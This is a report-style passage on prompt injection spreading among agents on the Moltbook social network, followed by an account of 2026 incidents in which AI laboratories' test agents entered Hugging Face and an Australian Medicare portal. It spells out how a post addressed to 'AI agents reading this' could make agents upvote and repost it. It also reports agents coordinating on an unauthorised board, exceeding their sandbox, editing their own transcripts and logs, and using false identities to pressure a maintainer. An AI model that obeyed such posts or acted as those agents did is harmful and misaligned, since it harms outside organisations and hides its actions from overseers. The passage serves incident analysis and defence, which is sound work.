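| Accounts active at any time up to 6 October | 184,909 | De Marzo and colleagues |

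By October, the number of accounts active each week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak.

The first and third rows give an average of 88 accounts per owner, but a few people probably registered many of the accounts. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. If the 1.5 million accounts include those, his test created a third of them, and the other owners average about 59 each.

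### How a post becomes an instruction

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the posts it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are orders. Prompt injection exploits this with posts, comments or messages that the model mistakes for instructions. On Moltbook, an attack could spread like this:

1. An attacker publishes a post that asks "AI agents reading this" to upvote it, and includes the command for doing so.
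2. An agent reads the post on its next visit, and its model treats the command as part of its task.
3. The agent sends the command with its own API key. The site accepts it because the key is valid.
4. The upvote moves the post up the feed, where more agents read it. If the post also asks agents to repeat the text, the agent publishes a copy under its own name.

The agent in this example has a real owner, a valid key and perhaps months of good conduct. Its identity shows whose agent sent the message, but not that the instruction came from a stranger. A good reputation can make things worse, because other agents may be more willing to act on the copy.

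Whether the text keeps spreading depends on how many agents read each copy and how many of them obey and repeat it. If 50 agents read each copy and 2% do so, each copy leads to one new copy on average. At 4%, the number of new copies doubles at each step, and the tenth step produces about 1,000. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection could spread through a whole network of agents in this way.

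The effect can also be delayed. Palo Alto Networks has warned that attackers can split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces, which an agent saves in its long-term memory and puts together later (Fortune, 2026). A check of each post on arrival might therefore find nothing.

### 506 injection attempts in 72 hours

The most widely cited count of posts containing instructions aimed at AI readers comes from Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026). Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first three days and found such instructions in 506 of the posts, or 2.6%. An agent that read 40 posts at random would have had a nearly two in three chance of seeing at least one of these.

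The 506 are posts rather than separate attacks. One account wrote 60 of them, and 59 of those were duplicates. Riegler and Gautam explain how they measured the posts' mood and grouped them by topic, but they don't say how they decided what counted as an injection. They recommend filtering for hidden tags and typical commands, so they may have searched for similar patterns, which would miss an instruction written in ordinary prose.

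They also didn't test whether any agent obeyed the commands. In the report they write that an agent "could" carry them out, but in the summary they call the manipulation techniques effective, which the count can't show.

The Decoder describes a separate test that measured how often injection attacks succeeded. When OpenClaw ran on Gemini 3 Pro, 91% of them worked. The overall security score was 2 out of 100 with that model and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5, so an agent's resistance depends heavily on the model its owner picks. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

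Later counts on Moltbook are higher, but they use different definitions. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a self-published paper, classed about 10% of 137,014 items as injection attempts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that 18.28% of more than 228,000 posts were toxic, manipulative or malicious. These posts included plain abuse as well as attempts to steal credentials or get agents to install untrusted add-ons. According to *No Agent's Land*, which appears to describe the same study, a language model helped classify the posts and people reviewed the high-risk samples.

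### Posts that anyone could edit

On 31 January, Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who can read and change its data, but Moltbook had not set any. Anyone could read the API keys of all 1.5 million agents and post as any of them. They could also read private messages, some of which contained keys for other services.

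Moltbook blocked access to the agents' keys within two hours of Wiz's first message. About an hour later, Wiz found that outsiders could still change existing posts, and proved it by editing one. Moltbook fixed that flaw 13 minutes after the discovery and finished the repairs at 01:00 UTC on 1 February.

The flaw undermined any vetting based on a post's content or author. An owner could have judged a post safe and sent an agent to it, but the text could have changed before the agent read it. An attacker could also have added an injection to a respected author's old post, and readers would have seen it backed by that author's karma. Karma scores were themselves doubtful, as one account in the database had 502,223 points and 18 followers.

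Signed posts would have exposed such edits. Moltbook's API keys couldn't expose them because the site kept copies of the keys, and anyone who got a copy could act as the agent.

### Telling agents from people

In Moltbook's first days, posts about machine consciousness, a lobster religion and the end of humanity made headlines as signs that agents were organising themselves. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of these posts. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days and examined when the agents posted.

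An OpenClaw agent runs on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a person can also prompt it at any time. To tell scheduled posts from prompted ones, Li measured how irregularly each account posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.3 and 14.5 hours give 1.01. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

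Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for this test. The test classified 15.3% of them as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because they don't have to post every time they wake up. If an agent posts with probability p at each waking, its long-run score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and counts as unclear even if its owner never intervenes. To score below 0.5, it has to post more than three quarters of the time. The method can also overcount autonomous agents, since a person can write a manifesto and have a script publish it every four hours.

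Li found no link between an account's timing and either its content or its owner's profile, so the main support for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown after the security flaw. All agents needed new keys afterwards. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the shutdown had irregular timing, and concludes that people came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did. The figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other.

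### How much of the coordination came from people

The clearest evidence of human coordination is a burst of comments on 5 February. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's initial data, and they posted almost all of theirs on that day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The most likely explanation is a single operator with a script, although the comments were more varied than usual.

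In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler similarly says that the worst manipulators among the agents "were instructed" to behave that way and didn't come up with the behaviour themselves.

The evidence on the famous posts is weaker. Li traced six themes to their first authors and found that none was clearly autonomous, but the timing method could classify only four of those authors. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous and timing has nothing to do with who starts a theme, there is about an even chance that none of the four would be autonomous. Posts hostile to humans became seven times rarer after the shutdown, which fits the idea that they depended on a few people, but the fashion could also have passed.

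Other studies report more interaction between the agents themselves. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them on others. But the response to rewards could also come from people rewriting their agents' prompts after a popular post. And a model that has just read 20 posts in one style may copy that style without any notion of a norm.

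Conversations were also shallow. In Li's data, when one agent had commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents in long discussions mostly replied to the original post rather than to other comments. Attention faded with a post's age much as it does on human sites, but a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit upvotes grow in proportion to comments.

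The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by TechRadar, offers a third explanation, that the agents replayed science fiction from their training data. If so, they could have produced the manifestos without a person writing them and without meaning anything by them.

The evidence supports the claim that people ran the largest campaigns and probably started several of the famous themes, but it doesn't show that they directed most posts. Some studies wrongly assume that people weren't involved at all. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, states that no human users take part, but Tenable's researcher disproved this by joining.

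The number of accounts that agree on a claim is poor evidence for an agent deciding whether to believe it. One owner can run hundreds of accounts, as with false identities in rating systems, and even independent agents may all be repeating the same post.

### Defences

An owner can start by limiting what the agent can do. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world a "lethal trifecta". An agent on Moltbook needs the last two, so its owner should withhold the first, for example by running a separate agent with no access to email, files or payments. An injection can then waste the agent's time or damage its karma, but can't make it publish the owner's bank details. This removes some of Moltbook's appeal, since the agent has little to tell others about its work. Limits also help when nobody is attacking the agent. During tests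 in 2026, for example, agents from AI laboratories entered other organisations' systems.

An owner can also separate reading from acting. One model, which has no tools, reads each post and fills in a fixed form with fields such as the topic, the language and whether the post contains a question. A second model, which has tools, receives only the form. An instruction hidden in a post can make the first model fill in the form wrongly, but the text of the instruction can't reach the second model. This protection disappears if the form includes a free-text summary, because the summary can contain the instruction. An agent that discusses posts needs their text, so the model that writes its replies should be able to submit a comment and do nothing else.

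Tracking where text came from helps with delayed attacks. The agent's software labels everything it stores, for example "Moltbook, unknown author", and keeps the label when the model summarises or combines texts. Before a payment or a deletion, ordinary program code checks the labels and blocks the action if the instruction can be traced to a stranger. Because the model doesn't make this decision, a persuasive post can't change it. But a text that draws on several sources has to take the label of the least trusted one, so after a few weeks of reading Moltbook, most of the agent's memory might be labelled as coming from strangers.

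An operator can adopt all three measures within its own system on its own, but the labels don't carry over to other operators' systems. When an agent reposts a stranger's text without its label, the next reader sees a new post that looks like the agent's own writing. To follow text from one owner's agent to another's, operators would need a common format for signed labels, and their agents would have to keep the labels when they quote or paraphrase.

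Moltbook itself could also block duplicate posts and limit how fast accounts post, which would have stopped most of the 60 posts from the busiest injector. Riegler and Gautam recommended both measures at the end of January.

Each careful operator also protects the others. If each copy of an injection leads to two more on average, the spread stops growing once half the agents that would have obeyed it no longer pass it on. But operators have less reason to check what their agents publish than what those agents read, because checking posts before publication mostly benefits other people's agents.

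## Tracing intrusions by AI laboratories' agents in 2026

Moltbook's users chose to send their agents among strangers, but in 2026 agents that AI laboratories were testing or training entered other organisations' systems without being told to. OpenAI ran some of these agents in an environment it meant to keep isolated, so they had in effect moved from the first of Reid and colleagues' three tiers to the open tier.

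The affected organisations needed to find out whose agents had been there, and the laboratories needed to tell them.

| Operator | Unauthorised access | Who noticed first | Operator told the affected party | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July, operator still unknown |
| OpenAI, at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 10 September | 24 September |
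| Anthropic, three cases | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google, three cases | May | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed in September |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it didn't know who ran the agents or which model they used.

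The targeted organization's own AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The organization had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the logs because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open model on its own computers.

Even so, Hugging Face could only guess at the model behind the attack. It suggested a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed, or an open model without any. In fact, an unreleased OpenAI research model was responsible for most of the activity. The technical report that OpenAI published in August explains how the two companies found this out:

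| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected activity in its own test |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
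| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

On 17 July, the two companies were in contact about an attack on one of them without knowing that the other's agents were responsible. Hugging Face learned who was responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

Three pieces of evidence connected the investigations. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an account at an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it had seen the attacker take them. Its investigators had also found the same account and the network name of an internal OpenAI server.

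Any one of these clues could have misled investigators. Several attackers can find the same leaked credentials, and an attacker can plant another company's server name to shift the blame. Taken together with OpenAI's records of what its agents did, the clues leave little doubt about the source.

OpenAI could have started looking sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, staff traced an alert to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. An outage on 4 July led to another investigation, but OpenAI reports that incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Testing resumed on 7 July.

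The August report also describes agents using Hugging Face users' exposed credentials on 13 and 26 May, in unrelated work. It is unknown when those users found out.

### How fast the agents coordinated

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the agents worked together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) states that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

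The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The message board opened on the afternoon of 8 July. If the exchange ended with the attack on 13 July, they averaged about one every six or seven seconds. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message. Later, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using the same method within hours.

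Agents with one owner can coordinate faster than two organisations. These agents had a shared place to write and could use each other's results immediately, while the companies' staff had to work out whom to contact and what they could disclose. But once OpenAI started investigating its own test on 19 July, it made the connection in about a day. Most of the delay came earlier, when neither company suspected that OpenAI was involved.

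The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. They took no payment from OpenAI. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well the company had investigated, so the account of the tracing comes mainly from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

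Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Dates and times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
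| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, informs Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

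The dates most often given, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart, but it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* dates the intrusion to 18 July, a month too late.

The government hadn't noticed the access in the Medicare case, so it had no investigation to match with OpenAI's. OpenAI found the case entirely through its own records, when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Without that review, the government might never have found out.

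OpenAI had the evidence in its records for up to 54 days before finding it. Its security team then knew about the incident for at least another 29 days before Services Australia learned of it.

The notice then went to the wrong address, which Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes as a public mailbox that researchers typically use to report possible vulnerabilities. The email called the matter a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia treated it as one, first checking whether the flaw was real and rating its impact as low. Staff might have moved faster if the subject line had said that an OpenAI agent had already entered the portal.

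OpenAI also had a more direct way to reach the Australian government than a public mailbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

OpenAI can report a flaw quickly when there is an established procedure. On 5 July, it discovered that agents had compromised a software package server it ran internally, and it told the software's maker, JFrog, the next day. Software companies have had procedures for such reports for years. There was no comparable procedure for telling an organisation that one's agent had been inside its systems, and doing so also exposes the sender to blame.

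### Anthropic and Google

Much less is known about the other two laboratories' cases. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions on 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the earliest one, which happened sometime in April.

One of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. Confirmation came in September, 93 to 152 days later. Anthropic's earliest case is older, although bzh.life calls Google's the first known case of its kind.

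These figures measure how long the public waited to hear of the intrusions. The affected organisations may have heard privately much sooner, or detected the access themselves. It is also unknown what evidence linked the intrusions to each laboratory.

### What could have shortened the delays

Four tools might have helped, each at a different stage:

| Tool | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | If the agent hides its identity |
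|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier in the agent's requests | Could have named OpenAI by 16 July | Useful only if someone had noticed the access | Fails |
| Reachable contact | Little use before the operator was known | Could have saved about a day and a half, perhaps more | Works once the operator is known |
| Shared incident channel | Could have prompted OpenAI to search its records from 16 July | Nothing to share before OpenAI's review | Works if the agent leaves traces that match |
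| Duty to notify | Little effect, since OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day | Could have saved up to 29 days | Works if the operator finds out |

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that outsiders should be able to verify which organisation is behind an agent wherever it operates. The proposed standards for agent identity could make this possible. If they had been in use, Hugging Face could have looked up the operator in its logs and called OpenAI before publishing anything.

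A contact listed with the identifier should reach people who can respond at any hour. Services Australia took about 36 hours to find OpenAI's email, and a weekend passed before it began checking the flaw. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

With a shared incident channel, the victim doesn't need to know whom to call. Hugging Face could have sent the AI laboratories a list of stolen credentials, server names and accounts, and each laboratory could have searched its own records for them. The list could contain hashes of the credentials instead of the credentials. Server and account names are easier to guess from a hash than credentials are, so a trusted intermediary could compare those privately.

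Such a channel would need rules about who may search and what they may do with the results, because a list of stolen credentials and affected servers could help another attacker. A laboratory that finds a match might prefer to keep quiet, so the channel would work much better if laboratories had to report matches.

The effect of a duty to notify depends on when the notice period starts. If operators had 72 hours from documenting an unauthorised access, OpenAI would have had to contact Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that.

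This rule would also give operators a reason not to review their records, because the notification deadline would then never start. If the deadline ran from the access itself, operators could miss it before they knew the access had happened. Regulators could instead require operators to check the records of agents with internet access within, say, two weeks, and to notify affected parties within three days of finding something. If every such check had found the access, Services Australia would have heard by 6 July.

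### When an agent hides its identity

As with shopping agents, a signed identifier doesn't help if the agent leaves it out, and a public website can't require one without excluding ordinary visitors. An operator can prevent the omission by having its network attach the identifier, but only while all the agent's traffic goes through that network. Some of OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a server rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, so their network address would point to that customer. The agents also used the credentials of real Hugging Face users, whose names could appear in the logs instead of OpenAI's. A wrong name can do more harm than a missing one if investigators pursue an innocent party because of it.

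False names can also mislead people directly. The UK AI Security Institute found that an agent used false identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into freely shared software. As in other Sybil attacks, a busy maintainer may give in to what looks like demand from several users. Tracing the accounts would take time, but the maintainer can review the change without knowing who asked for it.

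Investigators can still trace a hidden agent through its operator's records if the agent can't alter them. OpenAI's agents tried to edit their own transcripts and changed some logs. Greenblatt reports that the investigators saw no successful change to the original records behind the transcripts they examined.

Tracing an intrusion also requires records that distinguish one agent from another. Before July, many of OpenAI's research agents used the same credentials for the package server, so a login couldn't show which agent had made a request. OpenAI has since stopped using shared credentials for new work. Outsiders still can't trace activity inside the company's systems with their own logs, so they depend on the company to search its logs.

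### What has changed since

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In its August report, the company promises to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, who responds, who can stop an activity and who coordinates notice to affected parties "where appropriate". That wording lets OpenAI decide when notice is appropriate.

OpenAI also plans more automated monitoring of its models' actions and written reasoning. It ran the system that reviews agents' actions in its products on records from the Hugging Face attack and found that the system would have flagged many of them. If such a system had caught the Medicare access in June, it could have eliminated most of the 54-day delay. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, on an attack it already knew about, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary work.

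In September, OpenAI set public reporting targets of six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before the email to Services Australia. The targets are voluntary and concern publication, which can conflict with the affected party's wishes. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare case without mutual agreement. Delaying publication gives the affected party time to repair its systems, but leaves other organisations with the same weakness uninformed.

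On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

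The review was meant to examine why security agencies had missed the access. The prime minister's department ran it with several agencies, including Services Australia and the signals agency, so some of them were examining their own performance. The government has published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't check Marles's claim that the report showed Australia had very good cybersecurity protections.

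The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to set out how companies must report incidents, and Information Age expects dedicated legislation in 2027. Head Topics reports that the length of the reporting period is still unclear.

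Another recommendation is to create a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This could discourage companies from reporting incidents, since they would be supplying the evidence against themselves. The government expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties. OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. By November, the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

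*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already gives large AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to a state office. But most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and it doesn't require developers to tell the organisation whose systems their agent has entered.
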